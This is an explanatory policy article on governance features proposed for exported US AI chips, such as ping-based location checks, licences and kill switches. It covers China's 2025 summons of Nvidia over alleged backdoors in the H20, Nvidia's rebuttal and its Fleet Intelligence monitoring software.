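# Foreign distrust of governance features in US AI chips, and the precedents of Snowden and Crypto AG

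## AI chips, export controls and the features in dispute

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Because smugglers evade the restrictions, American lawmakers and researchers have proposed that exported chips include a way to show their location. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia over the alleged risk that its H20 chip could track its owners or be shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoor and urged American policymakers not to mandate one.

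Whether foreign buyers have good reason to distrust these functions, and whether their distrust reduces American vendors' sales, depends first on what the functions are. Public debate tends to conflate the different functions.

### What the chips do and why Washington restricts them

Unlike an ordinary processor, an AI chip performs enormous numbers of calculations at the same time, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. This suits it to both training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a mass of data, and inference, which is running the finished model. Large models need many chips working together, so the speed of the memory and of the links between chips matters as well as how fast each chip calculates.

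The US government's stated reasons for the controls are mostly military. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls are meant to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, preserve the American lead, and slow the growth of Chinese capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. Officials worry in particular about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of turning commercial technology to military use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites surveillance as a concern alongside military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and who gets one.

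The H20 exists because of these rules. In October 2022 BIS controlled Nvidia's two leading chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS closed this loophole. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) explains that a chip now needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default for China, if its "total processing performance" score reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip also had enough processing power for its area. Within weeks Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but very fast memory, which, as the Congressional Research Service notes, makes it well suited to inference. Because US rules had shaped the H20's limits from the start, a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what else Washington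 might have asked for.

The rules have changed repeatedly. In 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the more powerful H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The company did not explain why. Two days after that announcement, a new BIS rule took effect. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations there. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the rule to the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of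 a chip from its approved buyer or country to an unapproved one.

The disputed features are meant to address chip diversion. Once a chip has been exported, resellers can pass it on, and BIS has few ways of finding out. Nobody knows how many chips are diverted, but *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls diversion to China indisputable. A location check designed to show that a chip is not in China would be of little use on an H20 sold there lawfully, so the buyers affected by such checks would largely be outside China.

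### Four functions under one name

A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware or its software that lets someone other than the owner check or limit where or how the chip is used. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip, and it is usually closed-source and signed by the maker. The dispute involves four such functions, which give outsiders very different powers.

| Function | What an outsider gains | What it requires |
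|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | Whoever runs the checking servers learns roughly where a working chip is | New firmware and some software; probably no new hardware |
| Sending operating data (telemetry) | Whoever receives the data learns temperature and power use, and can infer how hard the chips are working | Sensors that the chips already have, plus software that the customer installs |
| Refusing to run without a licence | Whoever issues the licence decides whether the chip goes on working | New firmware for a simple version; new hardware for one that withstands a determined attacker |
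| Remote shutdown | Whoever holds the command can stop the chip at a time of their choosing | Firmware that obeys the command, and a network connection to carry it |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a firmware update for location reporting that would give each chip its own secret key and a narrow channel for answering outside servers. Nvidia has been developing its own version, which customers can choose to install. Proposals differ on who should run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chipmakers do it, while CSET would use an independent body certified by BIS to avoid conflicts of interest. Under either arrangement, the servers would still be subject to American law, which is presumably what a Chinese ministry would care about.

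Telemetry is the most ordinary of the four features. Data-centre operators need temperature and power readings to manage cooling and catch faults, so the concern is whether the readings leave the building. The CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group, points out in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that chips already transmit a great deal of such data, and offers this as proof that location reporting is feasible. The same fact could prompt a wary customer to ask where the data go.

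*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of the licence idea. A security module on the chip would check for an up-to-date licence key, issued by the manufacturer or a regulator, and block the chip if it found none. CNAS thought early versions could be delivered by firmware update, and estimated that a properly hardened design would take 18 months to four years. An owner could block a remote shutdown command by keeping the chip off the internet, but a licence would still expire and the chip would stop working.

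The four features are separate, and a location check alone cannot disable a chip, but they can be combined. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, describes "region locking", which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify. IAPS treats this as an optional addition and does not cover its design. Still, the location check would supply half of the mechanism. The other half, the ability to disable the chip, could be added later in firmware, since whoever controls the maker's signing key can change what the firmware does. Today an owner can usually decline an update, but under the CNAS design, users "would have no choice but to update" when someone found a security flaw.

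### How a ping check works

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* observes that the signals often fail to get through data-centre walls, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200. Most proposals rely instead on ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

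1. A trusted server at a known place, known as a landmark, generates a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key. In the account given by ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper co-written by a vendor of location checks, the key is unique to the chip and sits in an isolated part of the hardware from which nobody can extract it.
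3. The server receives the reply, stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
4. The elapsed time puts a ceiling on the chip's distance.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing answers in advance. The ceiling comes from physics. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back, so

greatest distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2).

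A round trip of 10 ms means at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. The true distance is nearly always shorter, because cables bend, routers add delay and signing takes time.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's papers place it in a data centre there. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so a signal needs at least 38 ms for the round trip through fibre. If the signed reply arrives in 10 ms, the chip is not in Shanghai. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive the challenge, but that computer lacks the chip's key. It would have to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature, so the reply would take at least 38 ms.

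If the reply takes 60 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km of the landmark, a range that includes Shanghai. The chip may be in China, but it may equally be in Singapore behind a congested connection, or the owner may have delayed the reply on purpose. Internet routes are erratic enough for this to matter. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long on average as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove where the chip is. At most it gives an investigator a reason to question the owner, and some of the owners questioned will be honest ones with poor networks.

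IAPS also calculated distance limits from real network measurements, using a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo, with a one-way delay of 4.665 ms, could be at most 933 km from the landmark. That excludes China, so the chip would pass the check. A chip in Shanghai, about 1,400 km from Osaka, would have a one-way delay of 24.24 ms and a limit of 4,848 km, which is too wide to show that it is outside China.

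Anyone can delay a reply, but to answer in time from beyond the maximum distance, an owner would need a signal faster than light in fibre. Avellar and Grunewald list private "dark fibre" lines among the ways to evade the check. These lines are faster than the public internet, so they can fool a system calibrated to its usual delays, but they cannot exceed 200 km per millisecond. Radio or laser links might, and a cautious verifier can instead assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The 10 ms reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km, still far short of Shanghai. Under that assumption, many more compliant chips could not be cleared, perhaps over half in IAPS's rough trials.

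The chip's signing key is the weaker point. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract the key, which casts some doubt on the vendor's paper's claim that it is "unextractable". With a copied key, a computer in Singapore could sign for a chip in Shanghai. An attacker who took over a landmark server could also falsify the timings. The method doesn't work until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so it misses anything that happens to chips stored in a warehouse.

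A ping check exchanges a random number and a signature, neither of which contains information about the data the chip is processing or the model it is running. The check does show that an identified chip is switched on and connected, and roughly where it is. The precision depends on the number of landmark servers. One server in Singapore can establish little more than that the chip is not in China, whereas IAPS reports that with a dense network of servers, recent methods bring the typical error below 10 km. IAPS lists detecting large clusters of chips among the possible uses of such precision, and a regulator might use this to estimate the size of a model in training. This use goes well beyond what an anti-smuggling check needs, and a buyer who fears surveillance can find it described in the supporters' own literature.

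### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden or deliberately built way to reach or control a system without its owner's consent. A kill switch is a function that lets an outside party disable a chip remotely. Some kill switches are backdoors, but others have the agreement of everyone involved, such as a company's ability to wipe its employees' lost laptops.

People who accept this definition of a backdoor can still disagree about what falls under it. Some emphasize secrecy. CNAS proposed blocking any chip without a valid licence, and wrote in the same document that its scheme needed no secret monitoring and no insecure "back doors". The two are consistent if a backdoor means a concealed or badly secured way in, because the licence requirement would be public and well defended. But public documentation would probably not reassure a Chinese operator whose chips had just stopped because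 an American regulator withheld the key.

It can also be unclear whether a buyer has consented to a feature. Nvidia can deny that its chips have backdoors while it develops location software because customers choose whether to install that software. If US law made the same function a condition of sale, buyers would still sign the contract, but they could not buy the chips without accepting the function. The meaning of "reach" a system is also open to dispute. The CAIS Action Fund agrees with Nvidia in rejecting backdoors and kill switches, and regards ping checks as neither because they do not compromise the chip's security. A regulator worried about foreign knowledge of where the country's computing power is located would want to protect the location information itself.

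All of these speakers may be telling the truth as they use the word. A more informative question is who can do what to the chip, and whether the owner could detect it or refuse. Buyers are weakest at detection. Because the firmware is closed, they mostly have to take the vendor's word that a chip has no hidden functions. Foreign governments have learned from two episodes to be careful with such assurances. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected data through American technology companies and tampered with network equipment on its way to foreign customers. For decades, the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG sold governments equipment that its secret owners, the American and West German intelligence services, had rigged so that they could read the messages.

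## The Chinese regulators' case against the H20 chip

The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration had let the company resume H20 sales to China, as Tang (2025) noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives the regulator's public notice in English. The CAC asserted that "serious security issues" had recently been found in Nvidia's chips. It said that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to include "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking, location and remote shutdown were already mature. The CAC therefore required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 chips it sold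 to China, and to submit supporting material.

The regulators' reasoning is that if US lawmakers want the feature and US experts say the vendor can build it, a Chinese buyer should assume the chip may contain it until the vendor shows otherwise.

How much the CAC was alleging depends on the word "mature". In the official English summary, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the technologies "of Nvidia chips have matured", which could mean only that Nvidia knows how to make them. The business outlet Caixin went further in *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025), reporting that the CAC held that the technologies were built into the H20. The notice fits the weaker reading better, since the CAC mentioned the H20 only when demanding an explanation and never wrote that anyone had found these functions in it. However, a demand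 to explain the backdoors in a product does imply that it has some.

The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. All three let officials summon a company when they discover significant security risks in networks, data processing or the handling of personal information. The Personal Information Protection Law also lets them order an outside compliance audit. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in its latest fiscal year, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

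When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it had not opened a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been far more serious. In 2023 it opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and companies under no such obligation became wary of dealing with Micron.

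Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor and sent the regulator a response. Three weeks after the summons, Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hoped the response would be "sufficient" and that talks were continuing. The CAC does not appear to have publicly cleared the H20 or confirmed a fault since. Meanwhile, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the chip, especially for government work.

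### The American statements behind the notice

The CAC did not name the lawmakers or the experts, but China's state broadcaster, CGTN, offered some names the same day. Its article *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) pointed to a location-verification bill that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May, and to remarks by Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who had designed computer chips. Foster had told Reuters in early May that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations also told Reuters that the company already tracks the location of AI chips across its data centres.

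The CAC had respectable American support on tracking but much less on remote shutdown, which nobody in the Reuters article called mature. Foster wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence, but Reuters described this as technically more complex than checking a location. Foster was still asking chipmakers, "How would you actually implement this?"

The shutdown claim may owe more to a 2024 CNAS report that proposed operating licences for chips. Chinese state media later cited it at length. CNAS wrote that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the features its proposals needed. Its examples were the iPhone mechanism that blocks unauthorised apps and Google's remote checks for tampering with chips in its data centres. Such features could form part of a licence system, but CNAS said explicitly that current AI chips had only some of the components.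 It mainly recommended that the White House set up a working group to get such mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips, which suggests that Nvidia's chips did not already have a complete system.

The US government came closer to the CAC's claim in the week before the summons, when the administration recommended in its AI Action Plan that the Commerce Department and other bodies explore "leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips. The word "existing" suggests that officials believed, as Foster did, that the chips already had usable features. The stated purpose was to ensure that chips were not in "countries of concern", so the plan is not evidence that anyone had switched on such a feature in chips sold lawfully to China. A Chinese official could still read the plan as a US policy of trying to do so.

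### How state media said a shutdown could work

The day after the summons, Meng Fanzhe, a commentary editor at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, rebuked Nvidia in a post headed "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" It appeared on the paper's commentary account on the social media app WeChat, alongside a chatty video version. Meng warned that a cybersecurity breach could have nightmarish results and that guarding against one mattered as much as protecting national territory. News outlets around the world reported the post as a *People's Daily* commentary, but China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that the newspaper never printed it. The post was official in a sense, but it lacked the authority of a commentary in the newspaper, which readers in China take as a statement of the leadership's agreed view.

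On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a more technical argument. Its *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes three ways to disable an H20.

The first is an extra circuit in the part of the chip that manages its power. The circuit, which needs no network connection, would wait for a trigger, such as a set number of running hours or a particular temperature or voltage. It would then cut the power to the processor or push the voltage into a range where the chip malfunctions. Yuyuan Tantian's example was a chip that shuts itself off after 500 hours of use.

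The second uses the firmware that starts the chip. At each start, the firmware would check the chip's location or licence. If the check failed, it would prevent the chip from starting, turn off some functions or slow the chip down. This is close to the CNAS licence design. Yuyuan Tantian added that Nvidia supplies the H20 almost exclusively to China, so triggering such a function would not harm customers elsewhere.

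The third route is CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Developers have to install updates to get the latest features, and an updated driver could carry the instruction that activates a dormant function. With an internet connection, the driver could also report the chip's location or copy files. An expert at the Chinese security company Qianxin told Yuyuan Tantian that a shutdown function would be relatively easy to add to the hardware during production, though costly. The expert said that software, alone or combined with hardware, offered the most flexibility.

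All of this is technically plausible, but Yuyuan Tantian gave no evidence that Nvidia had done any of it. The 500-hour timer can largely be ruled out, at least on the chips China already had, because customers would have noticed it. Five hundred hours is less than three weeks of continuous use, and Nvidia had been selling H20s in China until the US government blocked sales in April 2025. Customers would not yet have noticed a timer set for several years or a trigger tied to a later date.

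Yuyuan Tantian also overstated its American sources. It described the CNAS proposals as a mechanism designed by the United States, although they came from a think tank trying to persuade the government. It wrote that Foster's bill would make chip companies include backdoors. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause in the Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, that the act should not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The account's other complaints, that the H20 was slow and used too much energy for its output, are unrelated to whether the chip is safe.

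CCTV News made a better argument, which does not depend on the vendor being malicious. Its report, relayed by the Hong Kong news agency ET Net, distinguished functions that a manufacturer plants deliberately from remote-access functions that outsiders break into because the manufacturer managed them badly. It also listed malicious code that third parties slip into updates or components. Outsiders could likewise break into a badly managed location or licence function, even if the US government never misused it. Nvidia has used much the same reasoning in urging Washington not to mandate such functions.

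### Trackers hidden in chip shipments

Three days after the Yuyuan Tantian article, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips (carried by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge of the practice said officials tracked only selected shipments that were under investigation and at high risk of illegal diversion to China. American law enforcement has used such trackers for decades on other export-controlled goods, including aircraft parts.

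Five other people, all in the AI server supply chain, knew of the trackers and said they were usually in the packaging. Two of them described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, which had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and others inside the servers. They did not know who had put the trackers there or at what point on the route. According to the sources, BIS usually takes part in such operations, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes do.

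Nvidia responded that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it was unaware of any government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Both may well have been telling the truth. Agents can open a box in transit without the manufacturer knowing, so a vendor's honest assurance covers the product only as it left the factory.

*America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, a Xinhua commentary reposted by China Daily forum user sunnylin01 (2025), cited the trackers and the Chip Security Act as the instincts of a "surveillance empire". Some American observers also thought the Chinese had a point. Schneider and Zhang remarked in the ChinaTalk newsletter *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?* that China's security apparatus had been "onto something".

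The claim that American agencies were willing to track AI hardware covertly was right, but the trackers are much weaker evidence about the H20. They were separate devices, some the size of a smartphone, and a source had seen images of resellers removing them from servers. Investigators put them in shipments that were not supposed to reach China, whereas Nvidia was selling the H20 there with the US government's permission.

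The trackers are, if anything, slight evidence that Nvidia's chips have no working location function, because investigators who could use one would have less need to hide devices in boxes. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had told Reuters in May that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. An intelligence agency could conceivably have hidden such a capability from export-control officers, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

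### What a buyer can and cannot check

The CAC published no technical finding with its notice. It identified no suspicious circuit, firmware version or network traffic, and instead asked Nvidia to supply the evidence. The German technology outlet heise wondered which experts the regulator meant, and its article *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) reported no known confirmation that mature technology for tracking or remote shutdown existed. The article was more sceptical about tracking than the experts who had spoken to Reuters, but did not contradict them about shutdown.

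The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, posted the accusation without giving his own view. His readers were mostly doubtful. One quoted Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement had so little detail. Others analyzed the engineering, many of them under pseudonyms, so their arguments have to be judged without knowing their credentials.

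One reader pointed out that metal server racks and the buildings around them tend to block radio signals, so a shutdown command would probably have to arrive by cable, where an operator can filter it. Another observed that a GPU sits inside a computer and does not handle the networking. In a data centre that blocks outside connections, a remote function would do nothing unless it required regular contact, in which case it would disable the chip and the owner would almost certainly notice.

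These are good objections to a command sent from outside, but they do not apply to Yuyuan Tantian's timer or to an instruction inside an update that the operator chooses to install.

A careful buyer can therefore rule out some possibilities but not others. An operator who monitors all traffic leaving the data centre has a good chance of noticing chips that regularly contact an outside server. Disconnecting the chips from outside networks prevents both location reports and remote commands. Running them offline for a few months would reveal any licence that needs frequent renewal.

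A dormant function with a rare trigger is much harder to find. One of Schneier's readers proposed grinding and etching a sample chip layer by layer and comparing it with others known to be good. This destroys the sample, requires a chip the buyer already trusts, and reveals little about the closed firmware. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, warns that hardware backdoors can evade traditional security measures and that the global supply chain offers many opportunities to insert them.

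Nvidia has the same difficulty proving that the H20 is safe. It could give the CAC design documents and even source code, but the regulator would still have to trust that these matched every chip on sale. Schneier (2019) argues in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* that buyers have to trust computer technologies completely, and that "it's impossible to verify that they're trustworthy." This applies to complex chips from any country, so it isn't a reason to single out the H20.

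### A published plan as a reason for caution

The regulators' case can rest on what American officials said they wanted to do, even if the H20 contains no backdoor. The US government has legal power over Nvidia and has announced that it wants a way to locate exported chips. Some US legislators also want a way to stop the chips from starting. The buyer cannot fully check whether either function is present, so on this argument, waiting for proof would mean waiting until someone used one of them.

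Western governments have acted on weaker grounds than these. In a 2019 essay, Schneier described the concern that Beijing could require Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, to put backdoors in the 5G equipment it sold abroad, and could then eavesdrop on communications or take control in wartime. That concern did not depend on a published Chinese plan, whereas there was a published plan in Nvidia's case. Yang and Li report in *US doubles down on chip tracking as China flags Nvidia 'backdoor' fears* that a senior US official responded to the dispute by confirming that the administration was pushing to embed tracking features in chips.

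Two passages in the CNAS report make the argument harder to dismiss. CNAS advised that once the government had mandated the features, "they need not be used immediately", because having them installed would allow a quick response to later threats. A buyer who finds a feature switched off today therefore has little assurance that it will stay off. CNAS also suggested that Washington could relax export rules for "lower-risk customers in China" to reward chipmakers that add security features. Yuyuan Tantian cited this suggestion and concluded that Washington's decision to let Nvidia export the H20 to China raised significant concerns.

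There is no sign, however, that Nvidia added such features in return for permission to sell the H20. The company announced the chip before CNAS published its report, and the known price of Washington's permission to resume sales was a share of the proceeds. The age of the design is only partly reassuring, though, because a firmware update can change how an existing chip behaves.

The published CNAS proposals are a good reason to keep the chips off outside networks, to test updates before installing them, and to avoid using the chips where a sudden shutdown would be dangerous. China's Ministry of State Security had given roughly similar advice in July, when it suggested domestic chips and operating systems for key confidential posts. The proposals do not support the CAC's opening assertion that Nvidia's chips had serious security issues, and they covered every American maker of advanced AI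 chips, not just Nvidia.

In July 2026 the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills were about to go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence policy bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objected to "negative content about China" in the legislation. He warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and called on the United States to stop politicising and weaponising trade and technology. His quoted remarks were about trade and did not mention tracking, remote shutdown or backdoors, whereas the CAC's complaint a year earlier had been about security. The omission may mean little, because Liu was responding to three bills at once.

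## Nvidia's case against kill switches and tracking mandates

On 5 August 2025, five days after the CAC summoned Nvidia, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that some pundits and policymakers wanted hardware controls that could disable GPUs remotely, and that others suspected such controls already existed. He answered that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Although he named neither government, he was assuring Beijing, which had asked what was in the H20, that the chips had no such controls, and arguing to Washington that they shouldn't.

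Reber offered only the company's word for the factual claim, but his policy claim is an argument that anyone can examine. The two claims are in slight tension, because the more harm Reber attributed to a mandated control, the better he explained why a foreign regulator would worry about a country whose legislators wanted one.

Foster and CNAS had both proposed the kind of control Reber opposed, a licence without which a chip would not run. The Chip Security Act would require location checks rather than a kill switch, but stricter requirements may follow. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says the bill deferred more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study and a review. Reber discussed location checks only through a comparison with phone-finding apps, so each premise of his argument has to be examined to see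 how much of it applies to them.

### A single point of failure

Reber's first premise is defence in depth, the security engineering principle that designers should layer several safeguards so that no single weakness can bring down the whole system. A kill switch violates this principle by putting the power to stop every chip into one mechanism. Reber listed uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. The list also includes casino machines and game consoles, which have little to do with the data-centre chips under export control.

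The premise is a strong argument against a kill switch. An attacker who obtained the command could stop thousands of chips at once, and so could a software fault. An operating licence has a similar weakness, since chips would begin to fail if the issuer's servers stayed down past the renewal date. Nvidia's firmware-signing key is already a weak point of this kind, but a thief would still need owners to install the malicious update, whereas a kill switch would work without their help.

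The premise applies much less to a location check. Attackers who took over every server in a ping-based system would learn roughly where the chips were and could falsify the results, which might bring an honest owner under suspicion, but the chips would keep running. Any new software can contain a flaw that lets an intruder in, but the software experts cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report, thought that Nvidia could build such a check without compromising security.

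Reber's second premise is that hostile actors would find and exploit a built-in control. He cited Spectre and Meltdown as dangers that governments and industry hurried to remove. These two families of processor flaws, disclosed in 2018, could let programs read data they had no right to access. The flaws had gone unnoticed for years in some of the world's most widely used chips, which supports his suspicion of hidden weaknesses. But they were accidental, so they are weak evidence of how well a documented and tested function would resist attack. A hostile state would also have reason to put enormous effort into gaining the ability to switch off a rival's data centres, but much less into obtaining a rough map of them.

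### What the Clipper chip showed

Reber's historical evidence is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip scrambled communications, but the government kept copies of the keys so that officials could read the messages, an arrangement known as key escrow. Reber drew three lessons: researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system, centralized access gave adversaries a target, and the existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

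On the first of these, the history fits his argument less well than he suggested. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access to it, but did not let strangers read anyone's messages. The closest parallel for AI chips would be a smuggler who evades the location check, which is a reason to doubt that the check would work rather than to think it dangerous.

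Clipper better supports the point about confidence. Its government access was official and public, but people objected so strongly that the government gave up the programme, which shows that openness about a control does not by itself make customers accept it.

*The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives three reasons why the comparison with Clipper fails for location checks. Clipper needed special hardware, while a ping check could be added through a software update. Clipper was meant to expose the content of communications, which a ping check cannot access. Clipper was also a classified programme with secret algorithms, whereas under the bill companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

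The difference about content matters most, and it refutes any claim that a ping check repeats Clipper. The other two would reassure a foreign buyer less. If a function needs no new hardware, an American company can add it to chips it has already sold, which is close to what Chinese state media warned about. A buyer in Shenzhen or Riyadh may also see little difference between the US government and an American company legally required to report to it.

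The comparison with Clipper works much better against operating licences, because they too would give an outsider a key that governs what the owner's device does.

### The comparison with phone-finding software

Some supporters of chip controls point out that people happily carry phones they can locate or erase remotely. Reber replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." He compared a mandated kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

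This is the most persuasive passage in the post, because it identifies what a customer would resent. It also weakens Reber's case. Phone makers have given huge numbers of ordinary people the drastic power to wipe a phone remotely, without the disaster he predicted for chips. If that is acceptable, remote control is not "always a bad idea", as he describes hard-coded, single-point controls in a heading, and the real objection is to who holds the control. His contrast between hardware and software does little to help him either. An owner whose chip had stopped working would not care whether hardware or software had stopped it, and early versions of the CNAS licence scheme would need only new firmware.

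The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Reber's sentence to argue that ping software is not a backdoor by Nvidia's own standard, because it would be transparent and "controlled by the chip's owner". That claims too much, since an owner who cannot refuse the software has little control over it.

Both sides avoid the difficulty that phone-finding works because the owner wants the phone found, whereas an export check is needed because the owner may be the smuggler. A location feature passes Reber's test only if the owner can switch it off, which makes it of little use against diversion. One that the owner cannot switch off might catch smugglers, but it fails the test. When Nvidia announced its own location software, the technology site TechSpot judged that an opt-in product was unlikely to do much as enforcement.

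### Trust in American technology

Reber's last premise is that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Unlike the engineering premises, this one depends on how buyers react rather than on whether the control is secure, so it could apply to a harmless location check as much as to a kill switch.

DQ India's March 2026 commentary *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes the point more carefully than Reber did. It grants that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but argues that a government mandate would create the impression of deepening American control over the technology. Code that is acceptable as a product could therefore become unacceptable if the law required it.

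That is a prediction about customers, and Reber gave no figures for it. The closest test is what American vendors lost after the Snowden disclosures. The Chinese case does show that distrust can arise before a mandate, since the CAC summoned Nvidia over a bill that Congress had not passed. If proposals alone can alarm a buyer, some of the damage Reber wanted to prevent had already happened by the time he wrote, and voting the bill down would not fully undo it.

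### Fleet Intelligence

Four months after Reber's post, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software and had been demonstrating it privately. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that the company confirmed the software could indicate which country its chips were operating in. Earlier that year, according to Reuters, Nvidia had said it could not track its chips after selling them.

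The product, which Nvidia later named Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a monitoring service for companies that run large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia called it "opt-in" and "customer-installed" in its December 2025 announcement. It became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server that contains GPUs. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload, errors, the state of their memory and connections, and their driver and firmware versions. It sends these readings to an Nvidia cloud service, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. Nvidia also collects anonymous data on faults across all its customers to predict failures.

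A second function, attestation, checks that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia told its developers that the chip measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's servers then compare the measurements with the expected values for that firmware and return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20, it provides only monitoring.

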